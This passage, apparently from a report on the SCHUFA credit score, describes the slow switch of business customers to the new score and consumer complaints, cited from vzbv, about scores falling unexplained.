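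Many companies still use the older scores. SCHUFA says in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that about 25% of the businesses that used its six industry scores have switched, and it expects about 50% to have switched by the end of 2026. A customer may therefore calculate the new score correctly while the lender bases its decision on an old one. Similarly, CK received a favourable result that didn't match the assessment behind her rejection.

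Publishing the criteria has not ended complaints either. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) covers complaints from March to May 2026, including some from people whose scores had fallen although their behaviour had not changed. A new formula alone can cause such a drop, but people who asked SCHUFA why their scores had fallen did not always get a specific answer.
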